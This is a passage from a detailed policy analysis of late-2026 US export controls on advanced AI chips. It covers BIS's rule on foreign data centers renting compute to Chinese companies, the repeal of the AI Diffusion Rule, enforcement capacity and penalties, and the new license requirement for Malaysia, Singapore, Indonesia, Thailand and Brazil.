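Finally, the operator could carry on without a license. The chips are already in Japan, and if nothing about their use changes, it is hard to find a new export, reexport or in-country transfer for BIS to license. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99-Related Violations in China* (2026) notes that a change of end use or end user would count as a transfer. But an operator that served Tencent before the rule and still serves it has changed neither. This is probably why BIS threatens existing operators with future restrictions instead of fines.

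An operator that planned to close when its contract ran out might accept that risk, but one in Datasection's position, with 10,000 B300s intended for Sydney, probably couldn't. For most operators that want more American chips, the sensible course is to apply early and look for replacement customers while they wait.

### Were the earlier deals legal?

日本時事新聞 reported that BIS claims its older controls already apply when a Chinese company takes more than half of a data center's computing power. On that reading, the controls could already have applied to several of the known deals, including the one in Osaka.

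The older controls date from November 2023 and apply to companies with Chinese parents. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarizes BIS's May 2026 guidance as requiring a license for exports *to* such a company. In the November rule, BIS describes the same requirement as covering exports *for* such a company. The difference could matter a lot, because a chip that Aolani owns and ByteDance uses is arguably exported for ByteDance but not to it.

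Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and an operator would have good grounds to contest them. In 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS treated remote computing as a service outside the EAR, and Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar it before the November rule. BIS's May 2025 warning to cloud providers also supports the operator's case, because it applied only if the provider knew of a weapons or military intelligence use. That condition would have been irrelevant to the largest deals if renting most of a data center to ByteDance had already required a license.

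Morrison Foerster says companies have been unsure since May 2025 which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied, because some parts repeated older BIS guidance. The May 2026 guidance resolved that uncertainty for the test concerning Chinese parent companies.

BIS can also reasonably point out that the opinions were about the company that provides a computing service, not the one that ships the chips. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. If one Chinese company uses most of a data center for three years, BIS can say that this company is the real end user and the operator is a middleman. The operator would reply that its customer never received the chips. The operator's reading seems stronger for an ordinary cloud service than for a data center filled with chips at one customer's request.

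If the sale of the Osaka chips was illegal, the maximum civil penalty would be twice their $272 million price, or $544 million. The EAR's General Prohibition 10 could also apply to the chips. It forbids anyone to use, service or finance an item that they know was exported illegally. This makes applying for a license risky, because an operator would have to tell BIS in detail what it rented to whom, and BIS might conclude that the operator should never have had the chips.

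A criminal case over a past deal would be hard to win, since prosecutors would have to show that the company willfully broke the law at a time when BIS's published opinions suggested such deals were legal. BIS may find the assertions more useful for persuading operators to come forward.

### Penalties for companies

Anyone who ships chips without a required license now faces the ordinary penalties under the EAR. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to *Penalties*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For 334 B200s, enough to exceed the threshold, twice the value would be about $36 million. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) describes how a manufacturer of chipmaking equipment paid twice the value of the transactions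 at issue, which totaled about $126 million.

Companies that report their own violations usually pay smaller penalties. Exyte, an engineering company that failed to prevent transfers to blacklisted companies inside China, reported the transfers to BIS and paid $1.5 million out of a possible $5.7 million.

It is unclear how BIS would calculate a fine for an operator that breaks the rule by signing a new Chinese customer. The transfer is a change in how the chips are used rather than a sale, so there is no sale price to base the fine on. BIS could use the value of the chips or the value of the rental contract, and the two might differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

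David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement branch, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that these fines are too low to deter violators. His argument is more convincing for cheap components than for AI servers, where a fine of twice the value is already enormous. With servers, the more likely problem is that the violator is a shell company that can't pay.

Individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years, and criminal fines can reach $1 million per violation. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls it the largest chip-smuggling case ever. The case, which is still pending, concerns physical smuggling rather than remote access.

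BIS can also cut a company off from American goods with a temporary denial order, which a cloud operator may fear more than a fine. The order bars anyone from taking part in an export transaction with the company. BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company if it believes a violation is happening or about to happen. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it, for up to a year if there is a pattern of violations. The operator could lose access to spare parts as well as new servers.

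BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List even if it has broken no rule, and a listing has no fixed end date, so a listing is the most natural form for the "future export restrictions" that existing operators face. BIS could also send Nvidia or a server manufacturer a letter requiring a license for further sales to a particular operator.

Restrictions on a listed operator don't currently extend automatically to its subsidiaries, although a supplier that knew the chips were going to the listed parent would still need a license. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list's restrictions to companies that listed companies own, but it soon suspended that change. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place through January 10, 2027. If BIS then lets the suspension lapse,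 the restrictions will cover those subsidiaries five weeks before the February deadline.

### Threats against countries

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and lists what it may do about them:

- restrict imports from the country
- require new licenses for advanced chips going there
- downgrade its status in the US export control system
- put companies and people involved in the evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them

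The second of these would be easy, because the November rule already lets the commerce secretary add to the list of five countries that need licenses. Import restrictions would require other legal powers, but BIS has experience with those. It runs the national security investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act that led to tariffs on steel, cars and semiconductors.

"Tolerate" could be read broadly. Renting chips to ByteDance may be legal in Malaysia or Norway, and a foreign government normally has no duty to enforce American rules on its own companies. But BIS's annual report says that trade agreements require several countries to align their export controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement. The threats are meant to give other governments a reason to enforce the rules. They are probably most useful for getting permission to inspect and obtaining business records,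 since restricting imports from a whole country over a few data centers would be costly for the United States too.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement unit has a fiscal 2026 budget of $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 officials stationed abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Its budget a year earlier was $87 million. Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the unit's resources were "spread too thin" and that it should be "orders of magnitude" larger. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for fiscal 2027, which began in October. BIS as a whole requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

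BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so the number has about doubled since then if that count and the current one cover the same jobs. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported, apparently before the latest expansion, that one officer covered Australia and all of Southeast Asia. That area includes four of the five countries that BIS now considers high risks for diversion, and Datasection's Sydney site.

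In fiscal 2025 BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Its 12 officers posted abroad did about 88% of them, or around 135 each, which is more than two a week. Nearly all the checks were visits after delivery to see whether goods had gone where they were supposed to. They covered every kind of controlled item, so only some can have involved AI chips.

### Whether BIS can police rented computing power

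An inspector can count servers and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. Even a count can be wrong, as when Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 short. But if a data center secretly rents its chips to Tencent, the count will be correct because every chip is where it should be. Evidence of the rental is in contracts, payment records and usage logs, which a foreign company may refuse to hand over. The customer on the contract may be a front, and an operator can move Tencent's work to other machines in minutes. An officer who makes two visits a week has little time for that kind of audit.

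Large rentals are hard to hide completely. Journalists found most of the big deals through company announcements, trade records and people who knew about them. A cluster of 36,000 B200s costs billions of dollars and needs lenders, a building and a lot of electricity. BIS can also pressure suppliers, who risk penalties if they ship chips knowing of a prohibited use. If Nvidia decides an operator is too risky, it can stop the next delivery without BIS having to prove anything.

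Operators also depend on those deliveries more than smugglers do, because a cloud company has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive, while a front company can disappear after one shipment. For Nscale or Datasection, losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips could cost more than losing a Chinese customer.

This leverage is weaker against an operator that exists mainly to serve one Chinese company. If ByteDance provided nearly all of Aolani's revenue, Aolani would have little to gain by dropping ByteDance, and its investors could set up a new company to place the next order. The new company would have no record of serving Chinese customers, though a careful supplier would ask who was behind a billion-dollar order from an unknown company.

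BIS has a good chance of controlling the largest rentals, since it needs to watch only a modest number of operators and most of them want more chips. It is much less likely to catch a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips through a front company in a country with no resident inspector. Its leverage over operators also depends on its willingness to use it. After February 17, BIS will have to decide whether to cut off operators known to have continued without a license, including some whose customers are among the largest companies in China.

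## What was removed with the AI Diffusion Rule and what was kept

The November rule also deletes a much larger chip licensing system that was never enforced. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. The Trump administration dropped it 48 hours before that deadline, Kharon reported, but the text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. BIS has kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, and the new data center control depends on one of them.

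### How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries

Harithas (2025) wrote in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the rule might be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". Earlier controls restricted sales of advanced chips to named countries, while the AI Diffusion Rule required a license for every foreign country, with exceptions based on where the buyer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters.

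- Eighteen partners. Companies from these countries could buy chips for use there without a license. The list, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), includes Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but only ten of the European Union's 27 members.
- Arms-embargoed countries and Macau. BIS would presume that it should refuse a license, as before.
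- Everywhere else. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries. It included India, Poland, Switzerland and Malaysia, and each country had a limit on the computing power it could import.

The limit was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, per country for 2025 through 2027. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterward. A government that gave the United States certain security assurances could get twice as much, but the list of such governments was still empty in late July 2025.

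Buyers had two ways around the limit. One was an exception for small orders, which let each recipient import 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for a university or a small company. The other was to become a "validated end user", a data center operator that BIS had approved in advance. BIS had started this approval program for data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two.

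A "universal" validated end user had to be from the United States or one of the 18 partners, and could build in most of the world with a single approval. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A "national" validated end user needed approval for each country and could install up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. Both kinds had to meet security standards for their buildings, networks and staff.

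The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep chips from China. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that it was also meant to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. That is why it limited chip exports to countries such as Poland, which was not suspected of passing chips to China.

### The control on model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. People can copy them like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule made weights a controlled item for the first time, under the number 4E091, if the training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training took.

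The control covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A developer could still publish a model's weights for anyone to download, including in China.

4E091 also indirectly affected rented computing power. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud providers to treat helping to train such a model for a company from outside the United States and the 18 partners as a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for further checks, because the weights might end up somewhere that required a license. For example, if Tencent had trained a very large closed model in Virginia, it would have needed a license to send the weights to Shenzhen. The November rule has no equivalent, since it applies to chips going to data centers abroad.

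### Eighteen months in the regulations without enforcement

BIS's announcement of May 13, 2025 was a press release, and repealing a federal regulation normally takes another regulation. BIS promised to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule formally and replace it with a simpler one. On February 26, 2026 it sent the White House budget office a regulation that was supposed to do at least some of this, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By August the plan had changed again. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that industry might see as early as September.

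Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for canceling them. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

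GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, disagreed. It compared the case with an Education Department decision to spare student borrowers some penalties for a year. Those borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing, so their obligations hadn't changed. Commerce, however, had effectively suspended the obligations themselves, for everyone and with no end date. GAO also quoted Commerce's own prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which weakens the claim that the matter was internal.

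The GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted the press release to Congress. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress treats such a printing as if the agency had submitted the rule, which allows a vote to disapprove it. A successful vote would have canceled the policy of non-enforcement, but President Trump would have had to sign the measure or Congress would have had to override his veto. The formal repeal has made the question largely moot.

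### What companies didn't know

The worst confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule moved only part of the 2023 license requirement for companies with Chinese parents from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6. It moved the part covering the most powerful chips, those under paragraph a of 3A090 and 4A090, and left the part covering the weaker chips in paragraph b where it was. When BIS then stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a distributor could reasonably wonder whether it needed a license to sell Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary a weaker chip but not to sell it a Blackwell.

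On May 29, 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS replied two days later, on a Sunday. Citing Bloomberg, Tech Times reported that officials then spent the week arguing over whether there had been a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked buyers in Malaysia and Singapore. (The article says the gap lasted nearly 18 months. From the press release to the memo was just over 12.)

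Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS still enforced § 742.6 for buyers with a Chinese parent, but did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new worldwide requirement for other buyers. The policy is coherent, but a company could hardly have worked it out from the press release.

Moving the requirement from § 744.23 to § 742.6 had also made it stricter. Under § 744.23, an exporter broke the rule only if it knew the buyer had a Chinese parent. Section 742.6 has no such condition, so an exporter could be liable for an honest mistake, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* points out. BIS softened this by letting genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

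The GAO's decision also gave companies a longer-term worry, because the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. Pillsbury therefore advised companies to keep checking their deals against the AI Diffusion Rule even though nobody was enforcing it. A company that shipped chips to Poland without a license in June 2025, for example, could face a case until June 2030, during the next president's term. Repeal removes this risk for new shipments, but it's unclear whether it does so for earlier ones. A prosecution still seems very unlikely, because the company could point to BIS's public announcement that no license was needed in practice.

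### What BIS deleted

BIS has removed the worldwide license requirement, so there is no longer a reason for country limits. It has also removed control number 4E091 and some of the license exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. Companies no longer need the exception for the 18 partners because sales to those countries don't require a license.

The license requirement based on destination again covers the three country groups that BIS used from November 2023 (D:1, D:4 and D:5). BIS has added five countries to these groups. Chips for the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan still need a license, as they did before the AI Diffusion Rule and while BIS wasn't enforcing it, but chips for India, Poland or Switzerland don't.

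For most exporters, the text of the EAR now matches what BIS was already doing. But the loss of the small-order exception matters in the five added countries, and may change practice there. A Malaysian university that wanted 100 H100s would not have needed a license even if BIS had fully enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, but now it seems to need one.

### What BIS kept

BIS kept License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which lets private companies receive advanced chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store them, but not to run a data center. The company can't be in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there. A processor may be made in Taiwan, packaged in Malaysia and assembled into a server in Thailand. Without the exception, each trip would require a license now that Malaysia and Thailand are both on the list.

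BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which gives the United States authority over chips made abroad with American technology. Before January 2025, that authority applied only if the chips were going to country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A processor shipped directly from Taiwan to a Norwegian company in Oslo could fall outside the EAR. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the authority to every destination.

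Without this extension, Section 744.24, the new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies, would have a large gap in coverage. If the Norwegian company rented its chips to Tencent, BIS could require a license for the shipment from Taiwan to Norway only if it had jurisdiction over that shipment. A full repeal would have given up that jurisdiction. BIS presents the November rule partly as the end of a Biden-era mistake, but the new rule relies on the AI Diffusion Rule's broadest claim of authority.

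### The two approaches compared

The table shows how each rule would treat some transactions, assuming the Polish and Malaysian buyers have no Chinese customers and no foreign parent.

| Transaction | AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s for a cloud company in Poland | License, counted against Poland's limit | No license |
| 1,000 H100s for a university in Malaysia | No license | License |
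| 5,000 B200s for a Japanese company in Osaka that rents them to Tencent | No license for the chips | License |
| Tencent trains a closed model above 10²⁶ operations in Virginia and sends the weights to China | License for the weights | No control on the weights as such |
| An American lab sends such weights to an Indian company | License | No control on the weights as such |

The AI Diffusion Rule mostly burdened buyers with no connection to China, while leaving allied companies fairly free to rent chips to Chinese customers. The November rule instead mostly burdens operators with Chinese customers and their suppliers, who now have to learn about the operators' customers.

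The November rule also applies to much smaller projects. A Chinese company with 757 H100s, just below the rule's threshold, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even if the chips ran continuously at 40% of their peak speed. But the rule does not limit what other countries can build. An Indian company could assemble a cluster of a million chips without meeting any American security standard, as long as it didn't serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

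### Whether the old rule was worth keeping

BIS called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and few companies would have disagreed. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued more broadly that the rule would create a two-tiered world, in which a small group of countries dominated the rest, and that it might produce the opposite of what Washington intended. Most obviously, the 120 or so countries the rule limited might have started buying from China. This risk was small in the short run, since Chinese manufacturers couldn't meet demand at home, but it would have grown as they expanded. A country that had spent years planning around an American quota would have had good reason to switch.

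The rule's unequal treatment of allies was harder to defend. It split the European Union's single market between ten favored members and 17 others, so a company could buy chips freely for a site in Germany but needed a license or approved status for one in Poland.

The Biden administration argued in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology". Supporters of the old rule can also argue that a limit on a country's total computing power restricts China's access even if nobody knows who the customers are, while § 744.24 depends on what the exporter knows. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia comes to about 1.3 billion TPP, which exceeds the old rule's limit of 790 million for all of Malaysia through 2027. Aolani would therefore have needed validated end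 user status, and BIS would presumably have examined its owners and customers before granting it.

That argument works for the Malaysian deal but for little else. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would have used only about a tenth of Indonesia's limit, although BIS might have spotted the Chinese customer when it reviewed the license. Datasection's sites are in Japan and Australia, both partners, so its chips would have needed no license. § 744.24 is better targeted at stopping Chinese rentals than the AI Diffusion Rule, which was imprecise and left a large gap for allied countries.

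The end of the weight control is a more plausible cause for regret, mainly because 4E091 came with security standards for storing weights abroad and nothing in the November rule replaces them. As American companies put their best models in more foreign data centers, it is largely up to them to protect the weights. The control mattered less for keeping weights from China, since American labs with closed models don't generally give their weights to Chinese companies, and a thief wouldn't apply for a license.

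## License requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Since November 19, 2026, anyone sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil has needed a license. The requirement depends only on the destination, not on whether a Chinese company will use the chips, so it covers a server for a hospital in São Paulo as well as a cluster for ByteDance. The control on data centers with Chinese customers, § 744.24, depends instead on what the exporter knows and how much computing power those customers get.

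The license requirement also covers transfers within each country. A Thai bank would need permission from BIS to sell its used H100s to a Thai university.

Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion applies when the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) or the end user is such a company, and whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction. The reports are monthly. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that they identify the equipment, its processing capacity, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties to the deal. (Queiroz has the American buyer filing them. Morrison Foerster's version, in which the seller reports, seems more likely, since the seller is normally the one that would otherwise need the license.)

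### Two data centers in one industrial park

Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one build neighboring data centers in Johor, the state where most of Malaysia's new data centers are being built. Each company orders 5,000 B200 chips from the same server manufacturer, and neither has a Chinese customer.

For the American company, the manufacturer confirms who the ultimate parent is, ships the servers and includes them in its monthly report. The Malaysian company has to apply for a license first, which BIS could refuse or grant with conditions. If the building is ready before the chips arrive, a wait of 62 days, BIS's average in 2025, would lose the company about $23 million in rent at Datasection's rate of $3.10 per chip per hour. The company could avoid most of that loss by applying early. Persuading a bank to finance the building before anyone knows whether the chips will arrive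 would be harder.

If the American company later sells 500 of its chips to its neighbor, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs a license, but renting them to its neighbor is not a transfer. A Malaysian operator that can't get a license can therefore still get the computing power by renting it from a competitor.

It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a Malaysian operator buys chips and rents all of them to Microsoft. Microsoft never takes delivery, but the operator could argue that Microsoft is the end user and that the exclusion therefore applies. BIS has made much the same argument about Chinese companies that use more than half of a data center, so it would be hard for BIS to reject it when the tenant is American.

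### The evidence against each country

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's summary that the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a different standard. The rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The public evidence is much stronger for some of the five countries than for others.

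- Malaysia. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China by way of Malaysia and Thailand, including 400 A100s that arrived. Megaspeed's 17,544 GB300s arrived in Malaysia that same month. Its subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the conglomerate YTL, according to New York Times reporting cited by Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. (That could have been a legal rental.)
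- Singapore. Megaspeed has its headquarters there. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors later valued the servers at $390 million. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025 attribute 18% of its revenue to customers with billing addresses in Singapore, though less than 2% came from goods shipped there. Nvidia's explanation is that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices. This is plausible, but it means that the sales figures say little about where the chips are.
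- Thailand. Besides the November 2025 prosecution, at least one of the companies that BIS blacklisted along with Megaspeed is Thai.
- Indonesia. The best-known case is INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, in which nobody diverted anything. One of the blacklisted companies is called PT Megaspeed International. BIS lists it under Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, so there may be an Indonesian connection.
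- Brazil. Queiroz found that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of any diversion there.

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported a draft US rule to restrict AI chip exports to two of the five countries, Malaysia and Thailand, because of suspected smuggling to China, according to Stratfor's *U.S., Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed, which dates from 2024, might have first drawn attention to them. The scandal at Nvidia in the fall of 2026 came too late to have done so.

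### Why Brazil is on the list

Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). It is also far from the known smuggling routes.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the most likely explanation is a project under construction at Pecém, a port in northeastern Brazil. ByteDance's TikTok said in December 2025 that it would invest more than R$200 billion (about $38 billion) in a data center there.

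Other controls already cover sales to ByteDance and large rentals to it, but the control on rentals exempts recommender systems. If a Brazilian partner bought the chips and TikTok used them only to choose videos, neither control would apply. BIS describes no such exemption from the five-country requirement, so putting Brazil on the list closes that gap. This may be why BIS listed Brazil, but that is speculation, and BIS could have closed the gap more simply by narrowing the exemption.

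Politics may also have played a part in Brazil's inclusion. Relations between the US and Brazilian governments have been poor since 2025, when President Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods. Or BIS may hold classified evidence of smuggling through Brazil.

The absence of some other countries from the list is just as hard to explain. Several obvious candidates, such as the United Arab Emirates, already needed licenses. But Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, many of them reportedly for Tencent, are in Japan or intended for Australia, and neither country is on the list. Large rentals to Chinese companies would be a better reason to list Japan than Brazil. Smuggling wouldn't explain why Brazil, and probably Indonesia, are listed, at least on the public evidence.

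BIS seems to have picked Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand mainly because of smuggling, and Indonesia and Brazil because of Chinese projects, while leaving out close allies. "Diversion" is a poor description of the second group, since it means illegally rerouting chips, which renting them avoids.

### Which country might be next

The commerce secretary can add any other country to the list. BIS's summary gives no numerical test for adding a country, such as a number of seized chips, and describes no way to remove one. The two phrases about risk don't narrow the choice much, since about half of all countries might have a "higher-than-normal" risk.

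An operator that gave up on Johor and built in India or the Philippines would need no license for its chips today, but it might need one by the time the building was finished. If Chinese customers followed it there, the country would look more like the five already listed.

### What Malaysia has at stake

Malaysia probably has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 (Reuters, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing, 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

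Most of Malaysia's planned data center capacity doesn't exist yet. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani counts 117 data centers with a combined maximum power demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, but Reuters describes them as approved projects. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) puts the industry's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 6% of that demand. So the rule threatens future growth much more than the data centers already running.

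People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. This is hard to check because Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. An industry average of about half is suspiciously close to that limit, but not every data center in Malaysia is an Nvidia partner, and much of the capacity is ordinary servers.

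Lenders became nervous before BIS published anything. By November 13, about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stopped, and bankers expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. After the rule came out, a property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but hadn't left. According to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026), projects that depend on Chinese customers are the most exposed, and the industry already faced questions about financing and returns.

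The approval figures also suggest that the boom was slowing. Teoh gives RM95.8 billion of data center investment for the first half of 2026, or about RM48 billion a quarter. Subtracting the half-year figure from Mustaffa's nine-month total leaves at most RM27.7 billion for the third quarter. Approvals vary widely from quarter to quarter, so one quarter proves little, but the rule should not be blamed for any slowdown that began before October.

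The most pessimistic forecast comes from a former project manager in Shanghai, who told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, half of it for Chinese clients, because locking in a price could be worth more than the penalty for not using the power. If so, some of that capacity would never have become data centers, and the real loss is smaller than the forecast suggests.

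American projects should be much less affected. The United States was Malaysia's largest source of total foreign investment in those nine months, at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at about RM38 billion each. Google has a $15 billion project there. If Google owns the chips for it, its suppliers only need to file reports.

### Malaysia's permit, and its response to the rule

Malaysia had tried to deal with smuggling on its own. On July 14, 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported the American draft, it issued a directive under its Strategic Trade Act, which controls exports of weapons and sensitive technology. According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the directive uses a section of the act covering items not on the official control list, and restricts the export, transshipment and transit of powerful AI chips that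 might help with weapons of mass destruction. In practice, American AI chips now need a Malaysian permit to leave the country.

The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to prevent a US rule. The United States didn't issue one for another 16 months, though nobody has shown that the permit caused the delay.

The permit is hard to enforce because Malaysia requires no license to *import* AI chips. Without a reliable record of who owns the chips, it is hard to tell when one has left the country. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, Johari told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the new American rules for this reason. He asked Washington for the names of the importers.

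From now on BIS should have most of those names, because suppliers of American companies will send it monthly reports and suppliers of other companies will apply to it for licenses. It is less clear whether BIS will share the names, because US law generally keeps licensing information confidential unless the government finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The data also won't include the chips that arrived before November 19, which are the ones in the smuggling allegations.

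Malaysia could fix part of this problem without American help by requiring import licenses or making data centers disclose their users. Either step would make the country less convenient for investors, which may be why it hasn't taken either.

Malaysia's position on Megaspeed changed quickly. On November 10 Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence against it and no formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry said that it hadn't cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By November 18 Malaysia was investigating the company. A deputy minister then told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal reexports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and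 six other companies, Malaysia told data centers not to host them, lease them space or provide them services.

Johari immediately said that operators should comply with the rule, but he also wanted clarification about licensing and services to third parties. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that companies wanted the same clarification.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim sounded more defiant. He told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on companies from China or elsewhere, and that he had told Trump so in Manila. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said that American companies could export chips they made in Malaysia only to the United States, and that Malaysia would not stop Chinese companies from making chips there for their own markets.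 Those conditions aren't in the November rule, which requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia or transfer them within the country. Anwar may have been describing separate trade talks, or he may have confused them with the rule. Either way, BIS doesn't need Malaysia's consent to require a license from Nvidia's suppliers and customers.

By December 6, Anwar had called the matter "quite worrying" but under control, and Johari and another minister were to assess its impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

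### The other four countries

In response, two Singaporean ministries said they were consulting the affected companies and that they "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Singapore is on the list even though it has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure technology supply chains.

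Singapore's data centers have less room to grow than Malaysia's. The government counted more than 70 of them in 2024, with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, and it restricts new ones because land and electricity are scarce. The rule may affect Singapore more through companies that buy chips there for use elsewhere. A Singaporean company that wants to put 5,000 B200s in Johor needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, and its nationality doesn't exempt it.

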